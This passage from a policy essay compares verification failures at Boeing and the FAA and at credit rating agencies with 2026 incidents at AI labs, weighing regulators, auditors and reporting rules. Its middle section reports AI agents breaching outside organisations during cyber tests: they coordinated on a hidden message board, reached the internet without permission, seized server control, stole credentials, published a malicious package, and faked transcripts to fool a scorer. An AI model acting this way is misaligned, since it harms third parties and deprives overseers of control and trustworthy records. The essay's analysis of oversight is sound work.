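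Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing's 2012 test had already raised doubts about pilots' reaction times.

The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. Its own inspectors, instead of Boeing's, began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and later for each new 787. This let the FAA inspect aircraft directly as they left the factory, but it could not guarantee the quality of all the work done inside.

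In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a MAX in flight, because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month so that Boeing would put safety and quality ahead of speed. It has since relaxed the limits in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The FAA raised the cap to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Boeing completed the FAA's review for 47 a month |
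| July 2026 | The FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft |
| November 2026 | A new 737 production line still needed an FAA audit before deliveries could begin |

The production figures come from AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. An eight-month safety review preceded the July decision (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing was studying further increases that same month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) covers the audit of the new line. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification in May (The Spokesman-Review, *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*).

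By late 2026, the FAA had returned much of what it had taken away, but had made Boeing pass a review at each stage. The approved rate of 47 a month is 24% above the original cap but below the 50 or more that Boeing briefly reached before the crashes. These figures do not show whether the checks have improved. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changed aircraft, under which Boeing certified the MAX.

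The production cap is an interesting precedent for AI labs because it limits the amount of work that needs checking. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said its Renton factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing is therefore adding a line at another site. An AI lab could limit how much machine-written work it accepts until its reviewers catch up. But a lab that set its own limit would have NASA's old problem of deciding when to grant itself an exception.

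### Regulator or auditor

The FAA had the legal power to keep the MAX from entering service with a dangerous version of MCAS, but it lacked the staff, expertise and information to use that power well. Verification can therefore erode even when a regulator must certify the product. The lack of such a regulator for AI labs is still a serious difference, because after the crashes the FAA could do things that Boeing's own safety staff could not.

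An auditor could do some of these things. Here, an auditor is an outside body that examines a lab and reports what it finds but has no legal power to approve or forbid a product.

| Function | Would an AI lab need a certifying regulator for it? |
|---|---|
| Finding faults before release | No, if an auditor has enough access, time and expertise |
| Comparing the product with a written standard | No, but the lab must not be free to rewrite the standard |
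| Preserving a record for investigators | No, if a law or contract guarantees access |
| Withholding approval so that release is illegal | Yes |
| Halting use or capping output against the company's wishes | A regulator or another public body with legal power; an auditor can only recommend it |

The alert whose repair Boeing postponed shows why the written standard matters. It was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. FAA safety rules did not require the alert, but Boeing had included it in the design the FAA approved, so each aircraft it delivered had to have a working one. An auditor with that design and a sample aircraft could have found the discrepancy as well as a regulator could.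 Enforcing the standard is harder than checking it, and the House investigators complained in September 2020 that even the FAA had not held Boeing to account for the faulty alerts.

Boeing could not make the faulty alert acceptable by editing its own documents, whereas Anthropic could remove its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. An auditor can report and criticise such a change, but somebody else needs the authority to refuse it.

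Certification required Boeing to document much of MCAS's design and safety analysis, but many of the most revealing records were internal emails and memos that the FAA had never seen and that Congress obtained through its investigation. A contract could give an auditor access to comparable records at an AI lab, though the auditor would need to see the internal discussion as well as the finished safety report.

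The advice to protect checkers from the producer that employs them still holds, but it is incomplete. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that Boeing's representatives be able to contact FAA experts directly without fear of reprisal. Congress went further in December 2020 and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work. AI labs could give their checkers the same protected access to an outside auditor, and should add a duty to report bad test results even when no rule requires it. If the auditor employed its own checkers, they would not be on the lab's payroll, though the auditor might still depend on the lab for its fees.

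The outside body also needs enough people to deal with the reports it receives. The FAA had two technical staff assigned to each Boeing airliner programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of certification. Even if all four representatives had told them about the ten-second test, the FAA's staff would have needed time to work out what it meant for a system that Boeing was about to redesign.

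## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and who could order a halt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer in many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its agents had broken into three other organisations, in some cases as early as April. All these breaches happened during cybersecurity tests, which labs run to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. The tests themselves did harm, as did the leak check that damaged the Shuttle's putty.

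### Who noticed the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of who knew what. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but from 12 May some of them left messages for one another on a shared server. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

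On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the message board and to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents carried on until their heavy use brought the shared server down late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face.

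Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion within days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

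OpenAI discovered its own role through a separate alert. On 19 July its monitoring picked up odd activity on its research network, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

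Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and the company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert resembles the Shuttle's O-ring reviews in that the check worked, but people looked at the result and let the activity continue. However, NASA did this for years, and OpenAI does not explain the on-call advice, so the advice may have been a single misjudgement rather than evidence that a standard had slipped. The sighting in late May is closer to Boeing's ten-second test, which some employees knew about but the FAA did not.

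### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start looking for similar incidents on 23 July. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified all three breaches, which involved six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

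In the most serious case, Claude took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach at first had detected anything.

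In another breach, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI did not find out until August.

| Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breaches, April | 24 July | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks |
| First message on the agents' board at OpenAI, 12 May | Late May | A team inside OpenAI | About two weeks |
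| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | August | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Agents' takeover of an OpenAI server, 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | Nine days |
| Breach of Hugging Face, from 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
| The link between that breach and OpenAI's agents | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Nine days after the breach began |

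### How silent were these failures?

A flawed experiment can go unnoticed, but these breaches had victims who could notice the intrusion and complain. Whether they noticed depended on how good their defences were. Hugging Face, which runs a platform full of AI models, had built AI-assisted monitoring, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached did not know that an AI lab's test had entered their systems.

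A victim who notices a breach may still not know whom to tell. Investigators of a 737 crash know immediately who built the plane, and they can ask whether other 737s have the same fault. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but still could not identify the model behind them. The registry removed Claude's package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

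These failures are therefore better described as quiet than silent, because the labs already had evidence of them in their records, just as NASA already had data on the O-ring problem. Anthropic took about a day to find breaches that had gone unnoticed since April, which suggests that it could have found them much earlier if it had looked. An error with no victim is harder to detect, because nobody outside the lab has a reason to complain.

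This partly supports the lesson that accidents lead to reform. The breach of Hugging Face led both labs to change their testing within weeks, but Anthropic's own accidents led to no reform until another company had a more visible accident.

### Pausing compared with grounding

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it found one more version from that family still running and shut it down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also delayed its largest training runs and restarted the biggest of them on 28 August.

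Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It also temporarily halted AI training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents.

Both labs acted more quickly than aviation regulators. The FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash, whereas OpenAI shut down the test within about a day of the alert on 19 July. A company that controls the computers can stop its system faster than a regulator can stop a fleet spread across dozens of airlines.

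The larger difference is in how work restarts. The FAA grounded the MAX for about twenty months, until Boeing had corrected a list of specific faults. OpenAI found agents in control of one of its servers on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, without having to convince anyone outside the company that the fix was good enough. The fix lasted about a day. A regulator might also have missed the remaining weakness, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what had gone wrong, and whoever wrote the explanation would have had a good reason to ask what the message board was for.

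In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the test for restarting is the producer's own confidence.

A pause at an AI lab can also reduce verification. Inspectors can examine a grounded aircraft more closely than one in service, but when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, it stopped one of its checks on how dangerous its models are. A lab that halts its tests but continues to train or release models is verifying less than before. An order to halt testing for safety reasons should therefore also cover any work that depends on the results.

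### An investigation by invitation

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

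OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the agents' behavior, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also describes agents reasoning about the scorer, but the difference matters for prevention. Hiding the answers more carefully would help against agents that want to steal them, but it would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are looking for a way to get the scorer to accept it.

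The access was generous by industry standards. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. When the researchers said the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger one, and they ended up with about 1,300. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

OpenAI also limited the review to events from 26 June to 13 July and could redact any non-public information. The team says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes one. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope, as were the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The outside team could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not examine why a sighting in May and an alert in June had not led anyone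 to stop them. The public has only OpenAI's account of that, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing what happened.

The Challenger and MAX investigators learned most from this kind of question. If Boeing could have limited the MAX inquiry to how MCAS behaved in the last few days before a crash, the public might never have heard about the 2012 simulator test.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have needed to consider future invitations.

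METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would require the lab to train models specially for the investigation. A company might offer some of this voluntarily, but probably not all of it after an incident that might lead to lawsuits.

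### Who can stop an AI lab in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a lab to get a public body's approval before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it at home. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some public bodies can still act after a lab has taken one of these steps.

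| Law or agreement | Approval before training, internal use or release? | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | None | No halt power; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | No halt power; the state can seek fines |
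| US export controls | Only a licence for exports that the government restricts | The federal government can block access to a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026 |
| White House Accord | None | Each company can stop its own work |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | None in the sponsors' summary | The summary lists audits and reports, with no power to halt |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Authorisation before development and approval before deployment | A new federal department could order systems disconnected, changed or disabled |

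The European Commission has the strongest powers written for AI. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a computing-power threshold, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that ignores its demands up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it is doubtful that the Commission could have ordered the test to stop even if its powers had started a month earlier.

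California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Few other governments get this information, but if a summary is worrying, California can do no more than seek a fine of up to $1 million, and only if the company has broken the law. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Like these two laws, Illinois's SB 315 does not make a lab wait for approval.

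The closest American precedent for a grounding came in June 2026, when the federal government suspended Anthropic models under export controls, which are designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The government could therefore stop a lab's product without an AI safety statute. But export-control law does not define how safe a model has to be, and a suspended company, unlike Boeing during the grounding, has no safety test to pass to get the suspension lifted. Export controls also depend on a foreign person having access to the model, so they are a poor tool for stopping a dangerous test inside an American lab.

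Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, which raises criminal law as another possible basis for ordering a halt. The main American hacking statute covers people who access a computer intentionally, so it fits poorly when no person chose the target. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

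Six technology companies signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced the following:

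- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

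The second commitment for December is relevant to the breaches, and fixed dates are better than a general promise. But the order is odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. Each company also sets its own standards, so no auditor can stop it from relaxing them. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the President but faces no legal penalty under the Accord.

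Democrats won majorities in Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reports support in both parties for rules on advanced models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump resists measures that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

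The most developed moderate proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it with other members of both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. It would still not create a certifying regulator.

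Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a new department to regulate AI. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them. The bill would go well beyond creating an FAA for AI, because it would also pause advanced development until the department had its staff and rules in place, and permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields. It remains in committee.

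### Auditors and a body like FINRA

Supporters of outside audits argue that oversight is getting harder and that someone without a stake in the next model should do some of it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. An audit requirement would also be easier to pass than a licensing system, and it would not delay releases while a government agency learned to evaluate models.

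The breaches give some idea of what an auditor might catch. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet before the tests began, or live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal its problem sooner. An auditor could have asked for evidence that somebody had made those checks. At OpenAI, an auditor who read the file on the 27 June alert could have asked why the test was still running. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within six days of the restart, and much of the break-in took place over a weekend. An annual audit would almost certainly have come too late to stop them, and would have been useful mainly for testing whether the lab acted on its own alarms.

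Another option is a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its member firms, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI version could pay salaries closer to the industry's and change its technical rules faster than Congress can. If every major American lab had to belong, it would also weaken Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause, because a lab that stopped under a common rule would know that the rule also bound its domestic rivals, though not labs abroad.

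There are serious objections to both ideas:

**Capture.** Under the Accord, each company hires the auditor that will judge it. Paying auditors this way creates incentives long seen in credit ratings. Even METR, which takes no fee for such work, felt some pressure to keep companies willing to cooperate. A body like FINRA would depend on its members for money and for many of its experts, who might hope to return to those companies.

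The METR and Redwood team had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. It could not read them all, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. Outside expertise does not guarantee a competent check. The misconfigured environment belonged to Irregular, which specializes in testing AI models, and the FAA did not understand MCAS despite its decades of experience with aircraft.

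FINRA's threat to expel a firm works because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. An AI body without a similar law would have nothing to take away from a lab that ignored it. An auditor who found something alarming the week before a release would also have no power to stop the release.

The first two objections also apply to regulators that certify products, as Boeing's history with the FAA shows, so they are reasons to design an outside body carefully. Congress could meet the third by giving a public agency the power to act on an auditor's findings by halting a model or a test, which would leave most of the technical work to the auditor.

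### Would compulsory reporting have helped?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them. Airlines must also notify the Board immediately of certain events even when nobody is hurt, such as a flight control failure. This arrangement could work for AI even if Congress never created a certifying regulator, because investigators do not need the power to approve products.

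The 2026 breaches give mixed evidence on whether compulsory reporting would have sped up disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the breaches counted, OpenAI would have had until 4 August and Anthropic until 8 August, and both went public before then. New York's 72-hour limit would have been tighter. Anthropic found all three breaches on 24 July, told the victims three days later and announced them publicly on 30 July. A reporting law would matter more for a lab that did not want to disclose.

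Reporting deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident. A lab that never searches its records has nothing to report, and could conclude that it is safer not to look. For the Medicare portal and Anthropic's breaches, nearly all the delay came before discovery. A reporting duty would therefore need to come with a duty to search, such as a requirement to review test records at fixed intervals.

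What developers must report matters as much as the deadline. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A lawyer could argue that none of the 2026 breaches qualified. The message board in May and the alert on 27 June would have been even further from the threshold, yet somebody needed to hear about them in time to prevent the attack.

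OpenAI's own plans contain a better definition. The company is writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, and the triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whether or not anyone is hurt. A law could require labs to report the same events to an outside body. That body would need enough staff to read the reports, many of which would describe harmless incidents, as airlines' reports do.

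Anthropic's review is the best evidence that requiring labs to report incidents to an outside body would be worth the trouble. Anthropic began the review because a competitor had published an account of its own failure, and it found three breaches within about a day. If OpenAI had been required to report what it saw in late May, and the outside body had warned other labs, Anthropic might have searched its records almost two months earlier. However, someone would have had to recognise that the May sighting was reportable, and OpenAI's leaders did not do so at the time.

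Investigators would also need records that the agents could not alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test whether they could hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. Flight recorders are built to survive a crash, and an AI lab would likewise have to keep its logs on a system that the agents under test could not reach.

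## Credit ratings of mortgage securities: years of failure without a crash

Hugging Face could report the July 2026 breach because it noticed an intruder. A wrong credit rating, by contrast, may harm no one for years. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. By some accounts, three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings. Between about 2000 and 2007, they gave their highest grade, triple-A, to tens of thousands of bonds backed by American home loans, and most of the later bonds turned out not to deserve it.

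No AI was involved when the checking of mortgage securities failed, and for most of the period there was no visible accident. The ratings are therefore a good test of whether silent failures and overwhelming workloads set AI labs apart from older industries.

### How a pool of home loans became triple-A

To create a residential mortgage-backed security, an investment bank bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The bank divided the security into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only after losses had wiped out everything below it. Even a pool of risky loans could therefore produce a fairly safe top tranche if the lower tranches were thick enough. The rating agency's job was to decide how thick they had to be.

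The bank sent the agency a file describing the loans and the proposed tranches. An analyst ran the file through a statistical model that estimated losses, then took a recommendation to a committee, which voted on the rating. A surveillance team was then supposed to monitor the bond until the loans were paid off.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, found that Moody's model for ordinary mortgages gave little weight to a sharp national fall in house prices. The model tested loans in 1,250 economic scenarios, and house prices rose by about 4% a year on average across them. Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

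Banks also bought lower tranches from many of these securities, pooled them and sliced the new pool into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), most of which could again get a triple-A rating. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 fail. The chance of a loss is about one in 50 million if the bonds fail independently, but one in 20 if they either all fail or all survive.

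The agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but far too little. About three-quarters of the mortgages behind CDOs of this type dated from 2005 and 2006, so the same fall in house prices could hit nearly all of them.

The bank that wanted the rating paid for it. S&P charged up to $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO. An agency usually earned its full fee only if it issued the rating, and a bank could show the same deal to several agencies before choosing which to hire.

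### More ratings than the staff could check

In 2006 Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, or about 36 every working day. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reports these figures from a June 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's at the time. The 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Over 90% of the triple-A ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 fell to junk, the grades below what cautious investors will buy.

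The number of CDO deals that Moody's rated rose from 220 in 2004 to 749 in 2006. Eric Kolchinsky, a manager in the group that rated them, told the Commission that staffing had not kept up and that each deal was a crisis. His team had to develop new rating methods in its spare time. At one agency, a manager's staffing plan assumed that analysts worked 60 hours a week and still had too few of them, according to the SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008). The same report quotes an analyst who thought the model missed half of a deal's risk but that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

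The agencies could afford more staff. Senator Carl Levin pointed out at a hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that revenue at the three agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that Moody's and S&P had failed to assign enough resources to rate new products or test existing ratings, despite record profits.

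| Check | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| Confirming the facts in the loan file | Relied on the bank, because no rule required them to verify the data |
| Examining the loans underneath a CDO | Mostly relied on the existing ratings of the bonds inside it |
| Explaining why a rating departed from the model's result | Often kept no record of the reason |
| Monitoring bonds after the first rating | Did this less thoroughly than the first rating |
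| Applying the improved models of 2006 to older bonds | Left thousands of old ratings in place |

Only part of this is verification erosion. The rating agencies had never confirmed what borrowers told their lenders, so there was no such check to erode. But lenders were becoming less careful about whom they lent to, and not checking borrowers' claims, which had been tolerable when loan files were accurate, became dangerous. A company's verification can therefore become much weaker without any change to its own procedures, if it relies on someone else's checks and those decay.

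Other checks failed because managers refused to have the work done. In 2001 Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings, asked for data on the individual loans behind a CDO. A senior colleague called any such request "totally unreasonable" and told him to produce an estimate anyway. Raiter also said S&P had developed a better model, using about 2.5 million loans, but would not pay to implement it while he was there.

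The decision not to redo old ratings is the hardest to excuse. By 2006 both agencies knew that their ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs were inaccurate, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They corrected their models for new bonds but did not rerate the old ones, which would have meant admitting thousands of mistakes. Moody's also left ratings unchanged after its staff in Europe found, in early 2007, that a coding error had raised the model's results for another complex product by 1.5 to 3.5 grades. The rating committee made that choice partly to protect the company's reputation.

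### Why the errors stayed hidden

A rating estimates the probability of default, so one bond paying on time is weak evidence that its rating was right. Moody's benchmark for triple-A allowed for about one default in 10,000 over ten years. Suppose an agency gives this rating to 100 bonds whose real chance of default over that period is one in 100. Even if the bonds default independently, there is a 37% chance that all 100 pay in full for ten years, and the ratings would look accurate even though they understated the risk a hundredfold.

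Rising house prices also hid the errors. A borrower who could not keep up with payments could sell the house at a profit or refinance against its higher value, so bad loans rarely turned into losses. Once prices fell, many borrowers lost both options in the same year.

A bond traced by The New York Times (2008) shows how quickly a rating could change after that. Goldman Sachs had built it from $338 million of second mortgages to risky borrowers. Moody's and S&P rated its top tranche triple-A on 17 August 2006. Almost exactly a year later, Moody's cut the tranche to the lowest investment grade, and by 4 December 2007 it was rated junk.

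Investors could not easily check such a bond for themselves. Judging one mortgage requires information about the house, its owner and the owner's income, and The New York Times pointed out that no investor could know all this for the hundreds of loans in a pool. Many investors also had little reason to try. The law often required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so a high rating was useful to them even if it was wrong.

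A few outsiders saw the problem. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. compared the rise in house prices with the long-term trend, concluded that there was a bubble and bet against mortgage securities. A public index of subprime bond prices also fell sharply in early 2007, months before the mass downgrades. The failure was therefore hidden mainly from people who relied on the ratings.

The rating agencies' history weakens the claim that silent failures make AI labs unlike every industrial precedent. Silent failures do distinguish labs from NASA, which could measure burnt O-rings after each flight, and from Boeing after the first crash. But the rating agencies' failures were also silent, and the agencies let their checks decay for years while growing more profitable.

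The growth in work was not new either. The agencies could have hired more analysts or turned deals away, but kept selling ratings. An AI lab has the same options, although AI agents may produce work faster than any company could hire people to review it.

### Defaults as a public verdict

Each bond had a payment schedule, so when the payments stopped, everybody could see which rating had been wrong. On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued the previous year. In January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs in a single day. The correction came late and all at once because the ratings shared the same mistaken assumptions. The agencies had kept issuing new ratings until shortly before the downgrades began. S&P issued over 1,500 for mortgage securities in the first week of July 2007, according to the Senate Permanent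 Subcommittee on Investigations.

Conclusions in automated AI research would often get no such verdict. Suppose that an AI agent runs an experiment and wrongly concludes that removing certain documents from the training data makes a model less likely to deceive people. The lab removes them and trains a model, but doesn't train a second one with the documents left in for comparison. If the model later deceives a user, investigators would struggle to trace this to one experiment among thousands. By then, the lab may also have replaced the model but kept using the mistaken method on its successors.

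If an agent wrongly claims that a technique makes a model better at programming, customers and outside testers may notice that the model is no better. But they would be judging the finished model, in which a good technique can hide the failure of a useless one. Conclusions about rare dangerous behaviour are the least likely to be publicly confirmed or refuted, and mistakes about it could do the most harm.

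A lab could create its own version of the default date by attaching a specific prediction to each important conclusion and later rerunning a random sample to see how many predictions held. But this would use computing time and produce no new results, so a busy lab would be tempted to cut it.

### Did the fee bend the ratings?

There is good evidence that competition for business put pressure on rating standards. In May 2004 an S&P employee wrote, "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's", because S&P had demanded more protection against losses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published this email along with many others about competition. According to the Center for Public Integrity, internal documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the banks, which they called their clients. Mark Froeba, who joined Moody's in 1997, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission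 that analysts had at first feared losing their jobs over a wrong rating, but by the time he left they feared being fired for costing the company market share.

The pattern of ratings also suggests that banks shopped around. CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded than those rated by several, as one would expect if banks went to the most lenient agency and stopped there. The early 1970s offer a cleaner comparison, because Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In those years Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

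The agencies replied that they had made an honest mistake about an unprecedented event. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of Moody's said that the subprime loans of 2006 at first performed much as similar loans had in the recessions of 2000 and 2001, and that the trouble became clear only with data from the second quarter of 2007. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), the head of the team that monitored the mortgage securities Moody's rated likewise said that the company had believed in early 2007 that they had enough protection. S&P also said that it had not foreseen the severity of the downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*.

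This defence deserves some weight. Many people with no fee at stake were also wrong about house prices, and a shared mistake about prices would push every rating in the same direction without dishonesty. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, said that in 2005 he had not thought the CDO ratings were wrong, only that the company was spending far too little to get them right. The agencies can also point to corporate bonds, whose issuers pay for ratings too, and whose ratings held up much better in the crisis.

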